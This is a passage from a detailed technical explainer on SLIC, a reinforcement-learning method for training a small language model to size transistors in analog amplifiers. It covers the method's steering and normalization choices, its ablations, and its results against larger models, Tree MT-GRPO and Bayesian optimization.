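The model learns from all eight candidates, including the seven that the attempt doesn't continue from, so a complete attempt provides up to 8 × 8 = 64 replies for training.

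As in TL-GRPO, the eight replies share one history, so earlier turns can't affect how they compare. But TL-GRPO finishes an attempt before generating the alternatives, while SLIC generates them during the attempt and uses one it has already simulated as the next step.

The three versions of SLIC differ in how the program picks that candidate:

- **SLIC-Random** gives every valid candidate the same chance.
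- **SLIC-Greedy** always takes the one with the highest score.
- **SLIC-Softmax** favors higher scores but can choose any valid candidate. The probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to exp(score / τ), where τ is a setting called the temperature.

If three valid candidates scored 0.80, 0.84 and 0.96, SLIC-Random would choose each a third of the time, and SLIC-Greedy would always choose the highest-scoring one. At an illustrative temperature of 0.1, SLIC-Softmax would choose them 13, 20 and 67 percent of the time. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities would be 31, 32 and 37 percent, which is almost the same as choosing at random.

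Steering takes place only in training. In a test, the model writes one reply per turn and has to continue from whatever circuit results.

SLIC scores each reply by the circuit it immediately produces, which discourages changes that make a circuit worse at first but lead to a better design later. Li and colleagues acknowledged a similar weakness in TL-GRPO, but it could matter more in SLIC, where each set of changes modifies the circuit produced by the previous set.

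### The branching alternative

A method can account for later turns by following several candidates instead of one. Wei and colleagues proposed such a method, MT-GRPO, and Xu and colleagues adapted it to circuits as Tree MT-GRPO. At every turn except the last, each circuit branches into several new ones, so the attempts form a tree.

A reply's advantage is the sum of two parts. The first compares the circuit it produces with those of the other replies on the same branch, as in SLIC. The second is the average advantage of the replies that follow it, which also includes the advantages of later replies, down to the final circuits. If a reply has an advantage of +1.0 on its own turn and the three replies that follow average −1.2, its total is −0.2, so training makes it less likely even though it produced a better circuit than its alternatives. That is correct if the reply led to a dead end, but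 not if the next three replies just happened to be poor, and with only three it is hard to tell which happened. Xu and colleagues argue that combining the two parts makes it harder for the model to connect a set of changes with its effect on the circuit.

The tree also grows exponentially. With three branches per turn and no branching on the last turn, a tree of T turns contains 3^(T−1) complete attempts, or trajectories. The table compares the tree with SLIC's eight candidates per turn, assuming no attempt ends early.

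| Turns | Tree trajectories | Replies in the tree | Replies in SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 16 |
| 4 | 27 | 66 | 32 |
| 6 | 243 | 606 | 48 |
| 8 | 2,187 | 5,466 | 64 |

With four branches instead of three, an eight-turn tree would have 16,384 trajectories. Wei and colleagues call the computation prohibitive for long tasks. Their experiment had only two turns, and at that length the tree needs no more computation than ordinary GRPO.

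To make the comparison fair, Xu and colleagues trained the tree version with four turns and three branches, which comes to 66 replies per task, close to the 64 in an eight-turn SLIC attempt. The tree version solved fewer tasks overall than SLIC-Random, and its choice of words became sharply more random during training. The smaller groups might be the reason, because three replies give a much rougher comparison than eight. The shorter training attempts probably aren't, since SLIC-Random does about as well when it trains with four turns.

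### Separating validity from performance

Some replies produce no usable measurements, for example because a size is out of range or the simulation fails. These score −0.1, far below most working designs. If a group contains a failed reply, the gap between it and the rest accounts for most of the standard deviation, and the differences between the working designs shrink to almost nothing.

SLIC therefore calculates two advantages and adds them. The validity advantage compares all the candidates, counting a valid reply as 1 and an invalid one as 0. The performance advantage compares the scores of only the candidates the simulator could measure. The table shows the effect on a group of four, with one invalid reply and three designs that narrowly miss their targets.

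| | Invalid reply | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Advantage with joint normalization | −1.72 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Validity advantage | −1.73 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Performance advantage | 0 | −0.98 | −0.39 | 1.37 |
| Advantage with separate normalization | −1.73 | −0.40 | 0.19 | 1.95 |

With joint normalization, the four scores have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.42, so designs A and C end up only 0.38 apart. The three measured scores alone have a standard deviation of 0.068, and separate normalization puts the same two designs 2.35 apart. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by the number of candidates. The other common definition, which divides by one less, gives gaps of 0.33 and 1.92.)

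Design A's advantage changes sign. Joint normalization encourages the model to repeat this design, the weakest one that works, only because another reply was invalid. Separate normalization discourages the model from repeating it, though much less strongly than it discourages the invalid reply.

SLIC normalizes the rewards for validity and performance separately before adding them. This method comes from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA on training with several rewards at once. *GDPO* gives an example with two attempts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one attempt earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. Normalizing each reward separately makes the advantage for earning both twice as large as for earning one. SLIC still combines gain, power, bandwidth and phase margin into one performance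 score before normalization.

Even with separate normalization, dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate tiny differences. An engineer would consider three designs with scores of 0.900, 0.901 and 0.904 equivalent, but they would get almost the same performance advantages as designs A, B and C. Liu and colleagues tested GRPO without this division on a task where the model had to call software tools in a required format. The model learned to make correct calls but didn't learn the format, so leaving out the division isn't clearly an improvement.

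In SLIC, separate normalization raised the success rate by 6.2 points on in-distribution tasks, from 79.0 to 85.2 percent, and by 4.9 points on held-out topologies, from 60.4 to 65.3 percent. The gain on held-out topologies is less certain. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.1 to 9.7 points, and it is not statistically significant after Xu and colleagues correct for the number of comparisons they made, since among many comparisons a few will look significant by chance. The older 7-billion-parameter model also improved with separate normalization, by 9.6 points on in-distribution tasks and 3.8 on held-out topologies, which makes a real benefit more plausible.

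### What steering contributes

Xu and colleagues motivate RGRS partly by analogy with AlphaZero, the game-playing program that searches for better moves and then trains its network to choose them without the search. SLIC-Greedy, which always continues from the best design found, did much worse than the other two versions, even though this analogy would seem to favor it. The table shows Pass@1 within eight turns, in percent.

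| | In-distribution tasks | Held-out topologies |
|---|---|---|
| SLIC-Random | 87.1 | 70.6 |
| SLIC-Softmax | 84.3 | 72.6 |
| SLIC-Greedy | 66.5 | 43.9 |

SLIC-Random leads SLIC-Greedy by 20.7 points on in-distribution tasks (the rounded figures in the table give 20.6) and by 26.7 points on held-out topologies. SLIC-Softmax is slightly but significantly worse than SLIC-Random on in-distribution tasks, and its lead over SLIC-Random on held-out topologies is not significant.

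Xu and colleagues suggest that the other two versions benefit from more varied training attempts. The rules of the procedure point to two more specific explanations. One is that SLIC-Greedy trains the model in conditions unlike the test. Its training attempts always continue from the best of eight designs, but in a test the model must continue from its only design, which is often worse. SLIC-Random's training attempts are much closer to the test because they continue from typical designs, including bad ones.

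The other explanation is that SLIC-Greedy's attempts end too soon. A successful design always outscores an unsuccessful one, so SLIC-Greedy stops as soon as any of the eight candidates succeeds. If each candidate has a 30 percent chance of success, the attempt ends on that turn 94 percent of the time. SLIC-Random stops only if it picks a successful candidate, so it usually continues and trains on later turns. Consistent with this, SLIC-Greedy's results are close to those of a model trained on single turns, described below.

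The replies are consistent with this. SLIC-Greedy's replies became the longest of the three during training, and they often revisit earlier changes with phrases such as "Actually" and "let's revert". SLIC-Softmax's replies more often give a diagnosis, then a set of changes and their expected effects. After a turn that made the circuit worse, SLIC-Softmax recovered about as well on held-out topologies as on familiar ones, while SLIC-Random recovered less well on the held-out ones.

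Greedy selection was less harmful in the earlier experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model. All three versions solved between 63 and 65 percent of the in-distribution tasks. On held-out topologies, SLIC-Softmax solved 66.1 percent, SLIC-Greedy 58.7 percent and SLIC-Random 52.6 percent. Those experiments used a different technology node, three specifications and four-turn training, and it's unclear which difference made greedy selection less harmful. SLIC-Softmax is the only version that did well on held-out topologies in both sets of experiments.

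Other comparisons suggest that steering has a limited effect. SLIC-Random, the best version on in-distribution tasks, uses only the validity checks, not the scores, to choose where to continue. The validity checks also make little difference. When Xu and colleagues let SLIC-Softmax continue from invalid candidates too, its success rate fell by 0.6 points on in-distribution tasks and rose by 0.3 points on held-out topologies.

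The researchers also replaced SLIC's way of building attempts with TL-GRPO's, while using random selection, dynamic filtering and no bonus for exceeding the targets. SLIC's procedure did 2.6 points better on in-distribution tasks and 0.9 points worse on held-out topologies. Random selection may explain the small difference, since a randomly chosen candidate is much like the single reply the model would have written anyway.

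The version with TL-GRPO's procedure solved 73.8 percent of the in-distribution tasks, compared with 26.5 percent after imitation alone. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore doesn't depend on SLIC's way of building attempts. Both methods compare several replies to the same circuit, which is probably more important.

### Training length and history

The table shows how SLIC-Random performs when its training attempts have different lengths or its input contains different information. All versions have eight turns in the test.

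| Training | In-distribution tasks | Held-out topologies |
|---|---|---|
| One turn | 61.6 | 47.6 |
| Four turns | 89.5 | 69.3 |
| Eight turns (main version) | 87.1 | 70.6 |
| Eight turns, continuing after success | 85.2 | 65.3 |
| Eight turns, with the previous reply's full text | 76.8 | 55.7 |

A model that trains on single turns never practices working on a circuit it has already changed. In the test, it improves less from additional turns than the other versions do, especially on held-out topologies. Single-turn training also provides at most 8 replies per task instead of 64, so some of the difference could come from having fewer replies to learn from.

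Training with four turns is about as good as training with eight. This makes sense because when the main version succeeds, it takes an average of only 2.87 turns on in-distribution tasks and 3.16 on held-out topologies. The model can also use more turns in a test than it had in training. A company training its own version could therefore try four turns first, which would require at most half as many replies per task.

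Ending an attempt at the first success works better than continuing to improve the design, particularly on held-out topologies. Xu and colleagues suggest that continuing would suit a different goal, such as finding the best possible amplifier rather than just one that meets its targets.

SLIC's input normally includes the previous turn's changes and results but none of the reasoning. Including the full previous reply lowered the success rate by 10.3 points on in-distribution tasks and 14.9 on held-out topologies. The DeepSeek examples used to train the model lacked this text, so the unfamiliar format may explain part of the drop. Xu and colleagues also suggest that the extra text makes the relevant changes and measurements harder to find. Errors such as the wrong decibel conversions could contribute too, because the model would read them again in the next turn.

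Giving the model a longer record of its changes and their results, without the reasoning, seems to help. In a smaller experiment with SLIC-Softmax, 2,000 training tasks and joint normalization, extending the history from one turn to eight raised the success rate from 82.8 to 83.6 percent on in-distribution tasks and from 64.9 to 69.2 percent on held-out topologies. The longer history may keep the model from repeating changes that failed several turns earlier.

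Input length can't be the main problem with keeping the reasoning, because inputs with eight turns of history were longer. They averaged about 5,800 to 6,600 tokens, compared with 4,600 to 4,800 for inputs that included the previous reply's full text.

### The cost of training

The main reinforcement learning run took about 39 hours on two NVIDIA B200 data center processors. The shorter imitation stage before it used eight H100 processors, an older type. The finished model can run on a laptop, but training it requires much more powerful hardware.

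The run had 400 steps. Each step used 16 tasks, with eight turns per task and eight candidates per turn, which makes 1,024 candidate turns per step and about 410,000 in total. This total is probably an upper limit, because attempts that succeed early have fewer turns. The number of simulations is lower still, since replies that fail the first three validity checks never reach the simulator.

At 16 tasks per step, the run covered 6,400 tasks, slightly fewer than the 6,632 in the training set. The model therefore had little chance to memorize answers to individual tasks, although it worked on each of the 35 topologies about 180 times on average.

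SLIC's 410,000 candidate turns average about 11,700 per topology, similar to the number of simulations AutoCkt needed to learn a single amplifier. Each trial takes much more computation because SLIC's model writes up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning and proposed changes for every candidate. However, a single training run produces one model for all 35 topologies, and that model can also attempt circuits it was not trained on.

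## SLIC against larger models and other methods

Xu and colleagues compared SLIC with larger language models in two sets of experiments. The earlier set used the 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the 22 nm node. These tasks were easier because they had no bandwidth target, so a designer could lengthen transistors to raise the gain and ignore the loss of speed.

The comparison model in these experiments was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the Qwen model. The test had 196 in-distribution tasks on 31 topologies and 246 tasks on three held-out topologies. The table shows Pass@1 in percent.

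| | In-distribution, 4 turns | In-distribution, 8 turns | Held-out, 4 turns | Held-out, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 10.4 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after imitation | 36.1 | 47.6 | 22.5 | 33.9 |
| SLIC-Softmax | 58.8 | 64.6 | 59.2 | 66.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 67.9 | 43.0 | 58.7 |

On held-out topologies, SLIC-Softmax led by 16.2 percentage points after four turns and 7.4 after eight. On in-distribution tasks, it led after four turns, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished 3.3 points ahead. That difference is too small to mean much because, with only 196 tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives each score a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

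In both tests, the larger model gained more from the last four turns, as did a stronger competitor in the main experiments.

### The main test

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-4B, the 65 nm PTM and all four specifications, with 840 in-distribution and 240 held-out tasks. The table shows Pass@1 in percent. GPT-6-Astra attempted each task once, and the other scores with a reported spread are averages over repeated runs.

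| | In-distribution, 4 turns | In-distribution, 8 turns | Held-out, 4 turns | Held-out, 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 67.1 | 90.6 | 63.7 | 86.2 |
| SLIC-Random | 74.9 | 87.1 | 56.8 | 70.6 |
| SLIC-Softmax | 72.5 | 84.3 | 56.9 | 72.6 |
| Tree MT-GRPO | 64.7 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 58.3 |
| Bayesian optimization | 43.4 | 61.6 | 25.3 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21.2 | 38.6 | 14.9 | 26.7 |

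Bayesian optimization has no turns, so its columns show results with 96 and 192 simulations per topology.

### GPT-6-Astra

With a limit of four turns, SLIC-Random's success rate on in-distribution tasks was 7.8 percentage points higher than GPT-6-Astra's. With eight turns, Astra led by 3.5 points. On held-out topologies, Astra led at both limits, beating SLIC-Softmax by 6.8 points with four turns and 13.6 with eight.

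The totals don't show the large difference in results between the two kinds of amplifier. In the next table, the eight-turn SLIC scores for in-distribution differential-input amplifiers are calculated from the totals.

| | Turns | SLIC-Random | SLIC-Softmax | GPT-6-Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution, single-input | 4 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 77.6 |
| | 8 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 96.1 |
| In-distribution, differential-input | 4 | 64.8 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
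| | 8 | 82.4 | 76.2 | 86.0 |
| Held-out, single-input | 4 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 66.2 |
| | 8 | 46.7 | 52.9 | 93.8 |
| Held-out, differential-input | 4 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 62.5 |
| | 8 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

On the four held-out differential-input amplifiers, both versions of SLIC led after four turns and tied with Astra after eight. Astra's entire advantage on held-out topologies at eight turns therefore comes from the single-input amplifiers, where it solved 93.8 percent of the tasks and SLIC-Softmax solved 52.9 percent. The held-out set has only two of these circuits, so a different choice of topologies could have made the overall gap much larger or smaller.

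Astra was better at solving tasks that took more than four turns. Of the in-distribution tasks it had not solved after four turns, it solved 71 percent in the next four, compared with 49 percent for SLIC-Random. On held-out topologies, the figures were 62 percent for Astra and 36 percent for SLIC-Softmax.

SLIC's training may explain its fast start. It rewards each reply based on the circuit that reply immediately produces, which favors quick progress, and it gives the model practice on the in-distribution topologies. That practice can't be the whole explanation, because SLIC also led after four turns on the held-out differential-input amplifiers. Astra may be better at working out why earlier changes failed, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this.

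Although Astra ran only once, chance successes and failures largely average out over the 840 tasks in its overall in-distribution score. Xu and colleagues tested it in two batches of 420 tasks, and it scored 91.0 and 90.2 percent. If the tasks are treated as independent, the 3.5-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real but could easily be 1 or 6 points. SLIC's 7.8-point lead after four turns is much clearer. The researchers' published significance tests do not include Astra.

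The format of the test may matter more. Long's AnalogScout, the system for designs that must tolerate manufacturing variation, gives its language model much more freedom. The model can look up transistor properties in precomputed tables and decide for itself when to simulate. Each run ends with a summary of lessons for later runs, and the system keeps the three best acceptable designs. Most new runs start from one of these three, because small changes to a working design succeed far more often than fresh starts. The probability of choosing design j is proportional to

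exp(−(r_j − r*) / σ)

where r_j is the logarithm of the design's power, r* is the lowest such value and σ is their spread. If the three values are zero, one and two spreads above the lowest, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 percent.

In SLIC's test, the model has no saved designs to return to during an attempt. Long also found that 15.5 percent of the agent's requests during development exactly repeated an earlier design, so even a system with more memory wastes some requests. Astra might score higher in a system like AnalogScout, but SLIC's model might too, and nobody has published that comparison.

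Xu and colleagues tested no models from Anthropic or Google, so there are no scores for Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. An earlier Claude model had the highest pass rate in *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench*. The results also don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of Astra that OpenAI released in mid-November, just after the SLIC paper came out.

### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash

The result against DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is much more one-sided. SLIC-Random leads it by 48.5 points on in-distribution tasks (95 percent confidence interval 45.6 to 51.5) and by 43.9 points on held-out topologies (38.2 to 49.4).

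After training to imitate DeepSeek, the small model still scored 12 points below it on in-distribution tasks. Reinforcement learning then put the small model far ahead. The simulator made this possible because it can reward designs better than any that DeepSeek produced.

DeepSeek solved 35.3 percent of the tasks in the first batch of 420 and 41.9 percent in the second, which ran at a different time with the same prompts and model name. Xu and colleagues suspect that the hosted model or the software running it had changed, since Astra scored about the same on both batches. But the batches contained different tasks, and a gap this large could also occur by chance, perhaps one time in twenty. The gap doesn't affect the comparison much, because even 41.9 percent is less than half of SLIC-Random's score. Still, hosted models can change without notice, which is a practical problem that downloaded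 models don't have.

A more important qualification is that SLIC's model practiced on thousands of tasks with the same 35 topologies, input format and scoring rules as the in-distribution test, while Astra and DeepSeek had to work from general knowledge and the prompt. The comparison is a fair test of whether specialized training can make a small model useful, which is SLIC's purpose. It isn't evidence that a small model learns circuits better than a large one would, because the researchers didn't give a large model the same training.

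General-purpose models may still have considerable experience with other kinds of chip design. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its models had optimized circuits in its Jalapeño chip and improved the designs of RISC-V cores, which are processors based on an open standard. This work was digital design, which is quite different from choosing transistor sizes in an amplifier.

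SLIC leads DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash by nearly as much on held-out topologies as on in-distribution tasks. The model that Li and colleagues trained with TL-GRPO had a large lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 mainly on familiar circuits, so SLIC's result is stronger evidence of skills that generalize to new circuits.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also the only large open-weight model in the main test, so SLIC's 48.5-point lead over it may not hold for open-weight models in general. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has about twice as many parameters, was competitive with SLIC in the earlier experiments. Those experiments used different tasks and a weaker SLIC model, so they don't show how DeepSeek-V4-Pro would do in the main test.

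### MIT's claim

Zewe wrote in MIT's announcement that SLIC can train a small model to design analog circuits "as well as or better than a frontier large language model". If that frontier model is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the main test strongly supports this claim.

SLIC had mixed results against GPT-6-Astra. It did better on in-distribution tasks with a four-turn limit, and as well or better on the held-out differential-input amplifiers. With eight turns, it did slightly worse on in-distribution tasks and considerably worse on held-out topologies overall, where SLIC-Softmax failed 27 percent of tasks and Astra failed 14 percent.

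Some other versions of SLIC come closer to Astra. The SLIC-Random model trained with four turns instead of eight reached 89.5 percent on in-distribution tasks, 1.1 points below Astra. A 9-billion-parameter version reached about 88.9 percent on these tasks and 76.1 percent on held-out topologies. None of the published eight-turn totals matches Astra's on either set of tasks.

Zewe's later comparison with "open-weight frontier LLMs" is more accurate, although DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a small lead in the earlier in-distribution test. Ruonan Han, the SLIC paper's senior author, said in the announcement that small models can achieve "almost the same results as flagship models". This describes the in-distribution results well but overstates the held-out ones. All three statements refer to designing circuits, but the tests cover only amplifier sizing.

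### Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization solved 61.6 percent of the in-distribution tasks and 31.8 percent of the held-out ones, well below SLIC on both. The comparison depends on how many simulations each method could use.

Xu and colleagues gave Bayesian optimization 192 simulations per topology to match SLIC's total. That is SLIC's maximum on the in-distribution test, which has 24 tasks per topology and up to eight turns per task. But the held-out test has 40 tasks per topology, which raises SLIC's maximum to 320, so Bayesian optimization had only 60 percent of that number.

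SLIC stops as soon as it succeeds, so this mismatch is less serious than it looks. Assuming every failed attempt used all eight turns, SLIC-Random averaged about 3.5 turns on in-distribution tasks and 4.6 on held-out topologies, or about 85 simulations per in-distribution topology and 183 per held-out topology. That is about as many simulations as Bayesian optimization used on the held-out circuits and fewer than half as many on the in-distribution ones.

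The larger problem is that both methods had only eight simulations per task, far below the 100 to 300 that Oh and colleagues consider typical for standard Bayesian optimization. A design found for one target may also satisfy other targets on the same circuit, which could help explain how Bayesian optimization solved so many tasks anyway. The tests show that a trained language model needs fewer simulations for a new task, but not that it would find better designs if Bayesian optimization had its usual number of simulations.

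Bayesian optimization also needs no training, while SLIC's main run included up to 410,000 candidate turns. If a conventional search takes 100 to 300 simulations per task and SLIC takes about four, SLIC uses fewer simulations in total, including training, only after roughly 1,400 to 4,300 tasks. This estimate is rough because it counts only simulations and takes the search figures from other circuits. A company that needs a handful of amplifiers would use far less computation with a conventional search. SLIC makes more sense if many engineers use the same trained model, or if each simulation of a new design is slow.

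Lack of practice is probably only part of the reason for SLIC's low score on the held-out single-input amplifiers, because the tasks on these two circuits must be unusually hard for most methods. Bayesian optimization doesn't use the training circuits, so holding out a topology puts it at no disadvantage. Yet its success rate on single-input amplifiers fell from 70.5 percent in-distribution to 3.3 percent on the held-out circuits. The smaller budget per task can't explain this drop, because even with 96 simulations per topology it solved 54.3 percent of the in-distribution tasks. DeepSeek's success rate also fell, from 56.0 to 20.0 percent. Astra, however, solved 93.8 percent of the tasks on the two held-out circuits within eight turns.

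### Other trained methods

Among the alternatives trained from the same small model, Tree MT-GRPO came closest to SLIC overall. It did better on in-distribution single-input amplifiers, scoring 96.3 percent at eight turns to SLIC-Random's 92.7 percent. But it solved about 68 percent of the in-distribution tasks with differential-input amplifiers, compared with SLIC-Random's 82 percent. On held-out differential-input amplifiers, Tree MT-GRPO scored 65.0 percent and SLIC-Random 82.5 percent. Either Tree MT-GRPO's way of calculating credit or its smaller groups of replies could explain its lower scores on differential-input amplifiers.

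The main test does not include a conventional reinforcement learning policy such as AutoCkt, which is a significant omission for the in-distribution results. SLIC's training used about as many candidate turns per topology as AutoCkt needed simulations to learn one amplifier. A similar number of simulations could therefore train 35 separate AutoCkt networks, each much smaller than a language model.

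Those networks might do as well as SLIC on the 35 training topologies, but probably not within eight simulations, since AutoCkt needed an average of 27. They could not attempt the six held-out topologies without further training, so the held-out results are the best argument for using a language model. Li and colleagues similarly criticize black-box optimizers for being unable to use prior knowledge about circuits.

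### More turns and more attempts

SLIC's best success rate on held-out topologies rose from 72.6 percent with a limit of eight turns to 83.2 percent with a limit of 32. The returns diminish quickly. Going from four to eight turns added 15.7 points to SLIC-Softmax's score, while the next 24 turns added 10.6 points to the best score. Even with 32 turns, SLIC was 3 points below Astra's score with eight.

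This may still be a good trade for a user. The small model runs locally, so extra turns require only more computing time and simulations, and only the difficult tasks need them. If a circuit takes a minute to simulate, the simulations in a full 32-turn attempt would take about half an hour.

Another option is to start over several times and keep any design that meets the targets. The simulator can check each result, so one success is enough. Researchers measure this with Pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k separate attempts. The model trained only by imitation solved fewer tasks in 32 attempts than SLIC-Random did in one. Each attempt allowed up to eight turns, so the imitation-trained model could use up to 256 simulations per task, while SLIC-Random could use at most eight.

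The imitation model succeeded in 26.5 percent of its single attempts at in-distribution tasks. If it had the same chance on every task, 32 attempts would solve more than 99.9 percent of them. The actual share was below about 87 percent, so its successes must have been concentrated on some tasks, while it almost never solved others. On held-out topologies, at least 29 percent of the tasks remained unsolved after 32 attempts.

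Xu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the model more consistent in using strategies it already had. This is probably true for many tasks, but SLIC-Random must also have solved some tasks that the imitation model failed in all 32 attempts. The imitation model may have had the right strategy for those tasks and almost never used it, or reinforcement learning may have taught the model something new. Thirty-two attempts are too few to tell, because a strategy with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would fail 32 times in a row 72 percent of the time.

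### The choice of starting model

Reinforcement learning produced most of the measured improvement in Qwen3.5-4B. It raised the success rate by 60.6 points on in-distribution tasks and 50.7 on held-out topologies, compared with 24.2 and 15.5 for imitation. The same method was much less effective with older models. The table shows Pass@1 within eight turns. The scores for the 9-billion-parameter model after SLIC are calculated from its reported lead over the 4-billion-parameter model.

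| Starting model | In-distribution, after SLIC | Held-out, after imitation | Held-out, after SLIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32.2 | 13.3 | 24.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.8 | 11.4 | 29.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87.1 | 19.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.9 | 16.9 | 76.1 |

The comparison between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-4B is the most informative, because both had the main SLIC-Random training. Qwen3-8B has twice as many parameters but solved fewer than half as many tasks. Before this training, the newer model may already have had better knowledge of circuits, better reasoning with numbers or a better ability to learn from feedback. The training settings may also have suited it better. The experiments don't separate these possibilities.

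Qwen2.5-7B is harder to compare because it trained on only about 2,000 tasks, with four candidates per turn and no bonus for exceeding the targets, and used SLIC-Softmax with joint normalization. Separate normalization raised its scores to 41.8 percent on in-distribution tasks and 28.7 percent on held-out topologies, about the same as Qwen3-8B's. The same starting model had solved about 65 percent of the tasks in the earlier experiments, which had no bandwidth target.

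After reinforcement learning, the larger Qwen3.5 model scored only slightly higher than the smaller one on in-distribution tasks but 5.5 points higher on held-out topologies, even though it had trailed after imitation. A company choosing a starting model would therefore need to run at least some reinforcement learning on each candidate, because neither size nor score after imitation reliably predicts final performance.

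## Unfamiliar circuits, harder targets and other manufacturing processes

### A broken amplifier outside the training set

The second test run that Xu and colleagues print also comes from SLIC-Random. The circuit is a ten-transistor differential-input current-mirror amplifier, a held-out topology, and its starting design didn't work at all.

The input pair sends current through two load transistors. Two mirror transistors copy that current to the outputs, usually scaled up, and a sink transistor at each output draws a steady current to ground. The amplifier works only if the copied current roughly matches the current the sink draws.

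| | Start | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain (dB) | −123.2 | −118.4 | 40.2 | 36.2 | 28.4 | at least 26.4 |
| Power (µW) | 52 | 25 | 224 | 90 | 78.8 | at most 170.1 |
| Bandwidth (MHz) | not measurable | not measurable | 6.9 | 4.8 | 10.2 | at least 1.25 |
| Phase margin (degrees) | unavailable | unavailable | 8.5 | 23.6 | 46.8 | 30 to 90 |
| Score | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1.28 | |

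As with the folded-cascode run, the scores are a separate calculation using the training formula.

In the starting design, the mirror transistors had about 660 times the width-to-length ratio of the loads. Each load carried 188 nanoamperes, so each mirror transistor could have supplied about 124 microamperes, but the sink drew only 30 nanoamperes. The output therefore stayed 32 microvolts below the supply voltage regardless of the input signal.

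The model's first reply correctly described the mirror transistors as too wide and in triode, but its changes went too far, leaving the mirror transistors with about 1/36 of the loads' width-to-length ratio. The sinks were then much too strong, which probably pulled the outputs down to ground. In turn 2, the model weakened the loads and strengthened the mirror transistors again. Each mirror transistor and each sink then carried 24.2 microamperes, and the gain rose by 158.6 dB.

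Power was now too high and phase margin too low. In turn 3, the model cut the reference current by 65 percent and narrowed the output transistors, which brought the power within the limit and raised the phase margin from 8.5 to 23.6 degrees. The scoring formula gives no partial credit for phase margin, so the score rose only because of the lower power.

The last reply attributed the remaining problem to excessive gain and made most of the transistors shorter and narrower. This worked, but probably for a different reason. The frequency at which the gain reaches one, f_u, is roughly the gain (as a ratio) times the bandwidth, and it fell only from about 310 to 270 MHz. By the two-stage formula given earlier, f_u was 2.3 times f_2 at the old phase margin of 23.6 degrees and 0.94 times f_2 at the new margin of 46.8 degrees. So f_2, the frequency where the second source of delay sets in, must have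 roughly doubled. Smaller transistors have less capacitance to charge, which would explain the increase.

### Differences between the held-out circuits

SLIC-Random solved 82.5 percent of the tasks on held-out differential-input amplifiers, but results varied widely between circuits. The model solved 85.8 percent of the tasks on a cascode current-mirror amplifier with 40 adjustable values, the most of any held-out circuit. It solved only 15.8 percent on a common-gate amplifier, the circuit with the fewest transistors. In this type of amplifier, the signal enters at the transistor's source while the gate stays at a fixed voltage.

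The common-gate circuit lowers the average considerably. The published totals imply a success rate of 81.5 percent on the other five circuits combined, which is 5.6 points below the in-distribution result. The gap is 16.5 points when the common-gate circuit is included.

Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to how much each task requires the performance to change. The common-gate tasks require large increases in bandwidth and large reductions in power. The formulas for the single-transistor amplifier show why this combination is hard. Doubling the bandwidth at half the current requires cutting the channel length to a quarter, and the width then has to double to preserve the gain. These changes would reduce the overdrive from 0.15 volts to less than 0.04. At that overdrive, the formulas no longer hold, and a real transistor would have less gain than they predict.

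The best evidence for this explanation comes from testing the same model on the same circuit with two sets of targets. SLIC-Random's success rate on the cascode current-mirror amplifier fell from 85.8 to 53.3 percent on the harder set, which requires much larger increases in gain.

The researchers also ranked the six circuits by success rate and by several possible causes of difficulty, then compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation. For six items without ties, the formula is

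ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 35

where d is the difference between a circuit's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. For SLIC-Random and SLIC-Softmax, the correlations of success with the required bandwidth increase and power reduction were between −0.71 and −0.64.

Six circuits are too few to support a firm conclusion. Two unrelated rankings of six items would produce a correlation of 0.71 or stronger, positive or negative, about 14 percent of the time. The researchers also examined several factors, which makes it more likely that some would look important by chance. On the harder tasks, the correlation with power reduction disappeared, and failure was instead associated with the required increase in gain.

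Circuits with more transistors had higher success rates on both sets of tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how they built the benchmark. They tried to balance difficulty across topologies, so a small circuit could get demanding targets. Circuit size and required improvement are therefore not independent, and the correlations can't separate their effects. A better test would require the same improvement from every circuit.

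The required improvement also can't explain why GPT-6-Astra succeeded on common-gate tasks that were hard for SLIC. GPT-6-Astra failed only five of the 80 tasks on the two held-out single-input circuits, so it must have solved at least 35 of the 40 common-gate tasks.

The held-out tasks differ from the training tasks not only in their circuits but also in their targets, especially the required bandwidth. The lower held-out scores therefore reflect both differences.

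### Harder targets

The harder task set uses the same 41 topologies and size limits as the standard one. Only about half of its starting designs are valid, compared with about 70 percent in the standard set. The valid ones perform poorly on a specification that the researchers chose for its difficulty.

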